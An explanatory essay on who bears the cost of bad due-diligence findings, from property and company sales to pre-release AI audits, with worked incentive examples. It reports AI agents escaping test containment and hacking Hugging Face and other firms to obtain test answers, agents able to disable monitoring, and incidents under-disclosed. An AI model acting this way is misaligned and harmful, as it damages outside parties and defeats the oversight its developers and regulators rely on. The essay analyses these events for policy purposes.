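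Even a successful claim would not have covered BDW's whole loss. The judge estimated the reasonable cost of a planned clean-up at £1.33 million and BDW's chance of getting the price reduced by that amount at 75%, so he valued the claim at £1 million. He added that, without an assignment, it would have been unfair to hold the engineers liable for more than £300,000.

### When the examiner is at fault

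Darcliffe Homes lost its case even though it had a contract with its consultant. It hired the engineering firm Glanville in 2014 for a desk study of farmland near Reading, obtained an updated version in 2016, and bought the land for about £5 million in 2019. It then discovered that water had dissolved some of the chalk underground, which can leave cavities beneath a building. It claimed about £7.5 million from Glanville and a second firm, Ground and Water, which had drilled at the site in 2017.

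In *Darcliffe Homes Limited v Glanville Consultants & Anor* (2024), the High Court found that Glanville had been negligent. The engineer who prepared the first report did not specialise in ground conditions. She summarised data bought from another company without assessing it herself, and reported no problems with the site.

But a competent report would have needed only one more sentence, a general warning that chalk can dissolve. One of Darcliffe's managing directors said he might only have skimmed the report. Ground and Water already knew about the chalk when it did its own investigation. The judge concluded that the extra sentence would not have changed what Darcliffe did, so Glanville's negligence had not caused the loss. Ground and Water had settled before the trial, so Darcliffe did recover something. There seems to have been no appeal.

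The judge also said he would have set damages at the difference between what Darcliffe paid for the site and what it would have paid had the reports described the ground properly. On that basis, an examiner that misses a fault owes the buyer the amount the buyer overpaid, not the cost of the repair. If the seller's accountants had negligently missed the 50% tax risk and the buyer had a reliance letter, the buyer could expect about £3 million in damages, even if the tax bill came to £6 million.

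Buyers of companies have the same difficulty. Birkett Long's *Attempt to blame accountants for disappointment fails* describes a claim by the buyers of a health-club business, for which Ernst & Young had prepared forecasts on the seller's behalf. The buyers said that Ernst & Young had more recent membership figures and should have disclosed them. The judge found that those figures would have lowered the price by less than 1%, and the claim failed. Birketts, a law firm that negotiates reliance letters, thinks the letters still have some value after *Darcliffe*, but warns that they don't replace a buyer's own investigation.

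### The rule in England and in the United States

In England, a firm that writes a report is responsible to the client who ordered it, and to anyone else only if the firm has accepted responsibility towards them. A reliance letter is the clearest way to accept it. A disclaimer normally prevents responsibility to others, but a firm can weaken its disclaimer by dealing directly with the buyer. Macfarlanes' *Auditor's disclaimer may not have prevented liability to buyer* describes a 2023 case in which accountants had disclaimed responsibility to everyone except the company, then worked with its buyers on the final price. The judge allowed the buyers' negligence claim to go to trial but did not decide whether the accountants were liable.

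The law in some American states protects a wider group of readers. *Petrillo v. Bachenberg*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1995, concerned a plot of land that had passed only two of 30 tests of whether its soil could support a septic system. The lawyer for the land's owner took one page from each of two engineers' reports and gave them to an estate agent. Together, the pages appeared to show two passes in seven tests. The agent later bought the land himself, hired the same lawyer, and gave the pages to Lisa Petrillo, who agreed to buy the land for $160,000.

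Petrillo had no contract with the lawyer, but the court held that he owed her a duty because he should have foreseen that a buyer would rely on the pages. They carried no warning that they were incomplete, so a clear disclaimer might have changed the result. One judge dissented because she thought the majority had gone further than the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. The lawyer had passed on misleading extracts rather than written a report, so the case doesn't establish that every American examiner owes a duty to every foreseeable buyer. But an examiner in New Jersey has more reason than one in England to consider readers it never agreed to serve.

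### When it pays not to ask

A seller who investigates a fault may then have to disclose it. The New Zealand law firm Gifford Devine, in *Vendor supplied reports/disclosures*, says that if a property buyer cancels because of a defect and tells the seller what they found, the seller must disclose the defect to every later buyer. The firm therefore advises sellers to think carefully before asking the first buyer for a copy of their report.

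Suppose the family firm's owner hasn't yet hired accountants and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they would find the tax problem. If the owner would then have to disclose it and cut the price by £3 million, hiring them costs £600,000 on average, plus their fee. If the owner doesn't hire them, the owner can sign a warranty that the company has paid its tax "so far as the seller is aware". A later tax bill won't make that statement false, so the buyer bears the loss.

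The buyer can remove this advantage by insisting on a warranty without those words. The seller is then liable for a fault whether or not it knew about it, so it can no longer avoid liability by not looking. This gives it a reason to commission an honest report, since an early search might let it repair the fault cheaply.

### What protects the buyer

A buyer can accept a report that the seller chose and paid for because the buyer doesn't have to trust it completely. The buyer can check again, demand promises from the seller, pay less or decide not to buy.

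A check by the buyer can make disclosure worthwhile for the seller even if it misses the fault more often than it finds it. In the tax example, staying silent cost the seller £2 million on average, against £3 million for an honest price cut. Now suppose the buyer's own accountants have a 40% chance of finding the problem before the sale, and that the buyer would then insist on £5 million off the price because the seller had hidden it. The seller's expected loss from silence rises to £3.2 million (40% of £5 million plus 60% of £2 million), which is more than the £3 million price cut.

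Contractual promises protect the buyer against problems that both sides' accountants miss. A warranty or indemnity makes the seller pay, and a reliance letter gives the buyer a claim against the examiner, but only if the examiner was careless and a better report would have changed the deal. A lower price benefits the buyer without the need to sue anyone.

How much of this a buyer gets depends on its bargaining position. Bridgend's site was by the sea, where land for housing was scarce, and several developers wanted it. The council could therefore ask for unconditional offers, and BDW knew that conditions would hurt its chances. BDW could still have asked for the reliance letter, which would have cost it almost nothing, but if it had demanded weeks of extra digging, the council might have chosen another bidder.

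A buyer's other demands carry more weight if it can withdraw, because the seller knows it may lose the sale. Petrillo's contract gave her 45 days to test the soil and withdraw if she didn't like the results. The soil failed all six tests, and she withdrew. The seller refused to return her $16,000 deposit and she had to go to court, but the deposit was only a tenth of the land's price.

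## Who bears the cost of a bad finding before an AI model's release?

When an audit finds a flaw in an unreleased AI model, the developer has no buyer to share the loss with, and most of the people the flaw might hurt don't know the audit took place.

The costs of an audit include the assessors' fees, the computing power for their tests, and the time of the staff who answer their questions. These are usually small compared with the cost of acting on the findings. If an audit costs $1 million and the repair it recommends delays a launch at a cost of $50 million, a foundation that paid for the audit would cover about 2% of the total, and the developer would have almost as much reason as before to hope the auditor finds nothing.

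### An invented release

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model with a faulty safeguard. Delaying the release to repair it would cost the developer $50 million. Releasing it unrepaired carries a 5% chance of a serious incident. An incident would cost the developer $400 million in emergency work and lost customers, and would cost outsiders $2 billion, none of which they could recover from the developer.

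| Expected loss | Repair first | Release unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $50m | $20m (5% of $400m) |
| Outsiders | None | $100m (5% of $2bn) |
| Everyone together | $50m | $120m |

A developer that counts only its own losses releases the model because that is $30 million cheaper, even though it leaves society as a whole $70 million worse off. A better audit would not change the decision. Even if the auditor established that the risk was exactly 5% and explained how to remove it, the developer would still save $30 million by ignoring the report.

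Repairing a flaw saves the developer money only if the chance of an incident is above 12.5%, but it saves money for everyone combined once the chance is above about 2.1%. Between those two thresholds, the developer would lose money on a repair that is worthwhile overall.

In a company sale, the two sides could resolve this by bargaining. The outsiders would gain $100 million from the repair, so they could likewise offer the developer $40 million towards it, and both sides would be better off. But if two million people share the risk, each gains only $50 on average, and most have never heard of the flaw. A government could pay on their behalf, although a developer that expected the state to pay for repairs would have less reason to build the safeguard properly.

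The example also leaves out customers who lose by waiting. If the delay cost them $80 million, repairing the model would cost $130 million in all, more than the $120 million it would save. Releasing the model unrepaired would then have the lower total cost, but the outsiders would bear a $100 million risk for other people's benefit.

### What developers have paid

The best-documented findings of 2026 came from OpenAI's own monitoring and from a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, not from a commissioned audit. OpenAI still had to choose, as in the example, between paying for a delay and accepting a risk.

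OpenAI slowed its work in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

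The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

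Customers lost little directly, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other software companies kept running. OpenAI lost more than the eleven days, because it decided to begin a new run with more measures against such behaviour instead of restarting the affected one. It also had to strengthen the barriers around its training systems, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

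OpenAI also postponed a release during the pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar."

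There seems to be no public figure for what the pauses or the postponement cost. The marketing blog SmarterX puts the additional monitoring that OpenAI announced in August at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million a year running such models would pay another $20 million a year to monitor them, so a repair can keep costing money long after the launch.

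OpenAI's decisions are some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the example, because the company accepted delays that no law required. But its own expected losses were unusually high. Its agents had just attacked another company, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its president was due at a White House event on AI the day after it postponed Astra. In the example, the developer would repair the flaw out of self-interest alone if its own loss from an incident rose from $400 million to more than $1 billion. Self-interest explains OpenAI's conduct as well as concern for the public does.

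Competition, however, discourages developers from delaying a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic once pledged a similar pause but withdrew the pledge in February, arguing that the world is less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead. That could be true in the example. If customers tired of waiting and moved to a rival's model with the same flaw, the outsiders would still face much of their $100 million risk, and the careful developer would also lose those sales. The argument suits any developer that wants to release a model, but it is a good reason to apply a rule about repairs to every developer at once.

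### What the auditor risks

An auditor that reports the flaw gets none of the $70 million total gain from repairing it, and may lose the client. If the contract is worth $3 million a year and the auditor hoped to keep it for another five years, reporting the flaw puts $15 million of income at risk. A nonprofit that takes no fee risks losing access instead.

Tests can also cause harm themselves. 北京商报 reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got out of test environments run with an outside partner. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models broke into three outside companies, stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

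Outsiders can't see whether the contracts make the developer or the assessor pay for damage from accidents during testing. A large consulting firm might survive a $20 million claim, while a nonprofit might not. If developers made assessors liable, small assessors would have good reason to avoid the most dangerous tests, which are also among the most useful.

### What outsiders have paid

Hugging Face was not a customer for the models that attacked it. In July, OpenAI was running an internal hacking test with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the test answers.

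California's lawyers say the attack involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also reported access to several of the credentials its services use, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

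Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The staff instead ran a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on the company's own servers.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published what the incident cost. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents did. He wanted the computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage. By late July he had not sued, and OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request.

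OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that they had used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Three infrastructure experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that this would cost between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the processors from its research instead of spending extra money, which would have slowed the research.

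The damage to OpenAI's reputation could cost far more. Forlini expects the way OpenAI handles the affair to affect its share price when it goes public. If a company hoped to be worth $500 billion (another invented figure), a share price 1% lower would reduce its value by $5 billion, about 700 times the likely bill for processor time. A developer in that position has equally strong reasons to prevent incidents that become public and to keep quiet about those that might not.

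Unlike Hugging Face, two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Before then, they couldn't have asked for compensation, changed their passwords or warned their customers.

Both sets of incidents happened during testing, before the developer had decided whether to release anything. In the invented example, outsiders are safe until launch, so it understates what they can lose during testing.

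### Insurers are handing losses back to their customers

A company that uses AI might have to pay for harm the AI causes, because its insurance might not cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. If a gym's chatbot recommended an exercise that injured a member, and the gym's policy contained the exclusion, the gym might have to pay the claim itself.

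The exclusion is optional, but another law firm, Jones Day (2026), expects that insurers could use it widely because they rely heavily on these standard forms. The firm adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI, such as those from business interruption. A lawyer told the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) that by July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use the exclusions. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley applies to policies that protect directors and professional advisers.

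Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will cover the risk for a higher premium. Reliable assessments are scarce, as Freedman and Hadfield also point out, which makes that premium hard to set. There seems to be no public total of the losses that the exclusions have moved from insurers to their customers. For now, a customer that buys a model without asking about its audits may be accepting a risk that its own insurer has refused to cover.

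### When a developer pays for having known

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and the company's safety promises. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalties would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents during tests more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for OpenAI's processor time. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every customer who had received a misleading promise, the penalties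 for 100,000 customers would total $500 million. Civil penalties go to public funds, and the remedies that Xinhua lists include no damages for Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own published work. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise.

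OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Other authorities want to know what the companies knew. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded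 testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither demand has a publicly stated dollar amount. Investigators like these would want to read a commissioned audit with bad results.

In the invented example, a penalty for having known about the flaw can make repair the cheaper choice. Suppose the developer must pay an additional $1 billion after an incident if its records show that it knew. Because the chance of an incident is 5%, the penalty adds $50 million to the expected cost of releasing the unrepaired model. That cost becomes $70 million, which is more than the $50 million cost of repair. Any penalty above $600 million would make repair cheaper.

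But that assumes the developer already knows about the flaw. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a flaw and is deciding whether to commission a $1 million audit that would be sure to find it.

| Penalty for having known | What the developer does if it finds the flaw | Expected cost with an audit | Expected cost without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Releases the model | $5m | $4m |
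| $300m | Releases the model | $8m | $4m |
| $1bn | Repairs it | $11m | $4m |

A developer that never audits its model has an expected loss of $4 million, one-fifth of $20 million, however large the penalty for a known flaw. With the $1 billion penalty, an audit costs the developer $7 million more than not auditing. A penalty large enough to make the developer repair a known flaw therefore also gives it a stronger reason not to look for one, much like a company owner who avoids hiring accountants in order to have nothing to disclose.

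This deterrent doesn't apply to every flaw. If the repair cost only $10 million, the developer would make it out of self-interest, so the penalty would never apply. The audit and any repair would cost $3 million on average, less than the expected cost of not looking. The penalty discourages audits only for flaws the developer would not otherwise repair, which are the ones the public most needs an audit to find.

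Courts can reduce the problem by penalising developers that should have known. California makes this kind of argument when it calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint. If developers that skipped the audit faced the $1 billion penalty in more than 70% of cases, the audit would become the cheaper choice. To penalise them, a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have tested.

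### Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses

Ordinary liability for harm doesn't deter the developer from looking for flaws, because it owes the same amount whether or not it knew about them. If the developer had to cover outsiders' entire loss, an unrepaired flaw would cost it $120 million on average. Not looking would then cost $24 million, while an audit and any repair would still cost $11 million, so the developer would commission the audit and repair what it found.

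Victims rarely recover all their losses, though, because they have to trace the harm to a particular model, prove their case and find a defendant with money. If outsiders recovered a quarter of their losses on average, an unrepaired flaw would cost the developer $45 million, and the developer would release the model without repairing it. If they recovered more than 30%, the developer would repair a flaw it knew about, but it would not pay for an audit to look for one until recovery reached 35%.

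Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay that cost up front through the premium, which helps when the developer couldn't pay such claims itself. But if victims could collect only what the policy paid, a limit of $500 million would leave the developer with an expected cost of $45 million, and it would still release the model. To change that decision, the limit would have to be above $600 million, and the policy could not contain the exclusions that insurers are now adding to other policies.

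Insurers would also have to decide whether to cover known flaws. If they excluded such flaws, as insurers do in company sales, a developer that commissioned an audit could lose its cover for the flaws the audit found. An AI policy could instead keep covering a flaw while the developer repaired it within a set time.

Legal protection for certified developers can remove the incentive to repair that liability creates. Under full liability, the developer prefers a $50 million repair to a $120 million risk. If a certificate removed all claims by outsiders, the risk would cost the developer only $20 million. It would then save $30 million by skipping the repair, and could pay a verifier up to that amount, many times an ordinary fee, to certify the unrepaired model. If the certificate served only as evidence in court and halved what outsiders recovered, the unrepaired flaw would still cost the developer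 $70 million, so it would choose the repair. Connecticut's pilot is closer to this weaker protection.

### Protecting the people who look

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. One for auditors could stop a developer from suing them or closing their accounts if they tested a model in good faith, avoided harming others, and gave the developer time to fix problems before publishing their findings. A nonprofit with a budget of $5 million could hardly afford to spend $2 million defending a lawsuit, even if it was certain to win.

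That would remove one reason for an auditor to soften a report, and it would particularly help people who test released models without an invitation. It would help less when an assessor needs access to an unreleased model, because developers don't have to invite the assessor back. It also wouldn't change the developer's financial incentive. Even if an auditor with complete legal protection reported the flaw in the example, the developer would still save $30 million by releasing the model.

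The safe harbour shouldn't shield a careless assessor from liability to the people it harms. Liability would give an assessor that left a test environment connected to the internet a reason to check the connection next time. A better rule would protect the assessor from retaliation over its findings but leave it responsible for damage caused by its tests.

A different safe harbour would keep the audit report out of court. In the example, this would remove the penalty for having known and cut the developer's cost of auditing from $11 million to $5 million, only $1 million more than not auditing. But the developer would go back to releasing the unrepaired model, and the victims would lose their best evidence.

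Lawmakers could protect the report only if the developer repaired the flaw before release. The developer would then repair any flaw it found, but looking would again cost it $11 million, so it would rather not look. As long as someone else bears the outsiders' losses, protecting the report can encourage this developer to look or to repair, but not both.

### Telling a regulator, and stopping the release

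A duty to report bad findings to a regulator would make it much harder for a developer to deny later that it knew about them. If audits were voluntary, this would give developers another reason not to commission one. The duty works better alongside a requirement to be audited, and the FRONTIER Act would impose both on the largest developers.

Even then, a developer can choose an auditor who is unlikely to find much. Suppose it must hire an auditor and faces the $1 billion penalty if it ignores a flaw. A thorough auditor is certain to find the flaw, while a weak one charges the same fee and has a 10% chance of finding it. Including the fee, the thorough audit costs the developer $11 million on average and the weak one $5.6 million. The developer saves an average of $5.4 million by choosing the weak auditor, even if that auditor reports everything it finds.

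A duty to report would at least limit the developer's discretion over what counts as an incident. Freedman and Hadfield, who both support the FRONTIER Act, say that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is fair for Anthropic's incidents, which the affected companies had mostly missed. It is slightly overstated for the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face itself disclosed on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 may exist because most of the others were trivial, but a regulator with all 80 reports could check.

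A right to hold a release goes further than the other remedies because the developer can no longer ship the flaw. The developer must pay the $50 million, and outsiders no longer face the $100 million risk. But the authority needs a good audit to use this power well. If it held every model for repairs when only one in five had the flaw, the delays would cost $50 million per model and save $24 million on average. If it used a $1 million audit to identify the flawed models and held only those, the average cost would fall to $11 million and the saving would still be $24 million.

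An official who held back a sound model would face an angry developer and its waiting customers, while one who approved a flawed model would probably see nothing go wrong, because 19 out of 20 such releases would cause no incident. An authority could therefore become too lenient even if no developer paid it. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, because outsiders could then see which warnings the authority had overruled.

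The regulator's power would also have to begin before release. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that could only block releases could not have intervened.

### Which of a buyer's protections does the public have?

Someone buying a company can check the seller's report, but the public depends on others to check an AI developer's audit, mainly government testers and assessors to whom developers grant access. Hugging Face discovered the flaw in OpenAI's containment by finding intruders on its own servers, but relying on such discoveries means finding flaws only after they have harmed someone.

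A buyer can also demand promises and claim money if they are false. Developers make promises to the public in their safety frameworks and announcements, and California is suing to hold OpenAI to some of them. If the state wins, other developers may take more care to match their public statements to their internal reports. But an individual still has nothing like a warranty, which would pay a named person for a specific loss.

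Only buyers can insist on a lower price. A hospital can ask the developer for a discount or an indemnity, and investors can offer less for the developer's shares. Investors may even offer less because of risks to strangers if they expect lawsuits, but the strangers receive none of the money saved.

The public differs from a buyer most in how little power it has to refuse the deal. A customer that distrusts a model can choose not to use it, but the model's agents can still get into other people's computers. Only a government can refuse on everyone's behalf. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power, but only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The reported harm from the break-in at Hugging Face was far below the bill's thresholds for casualties or property damage.
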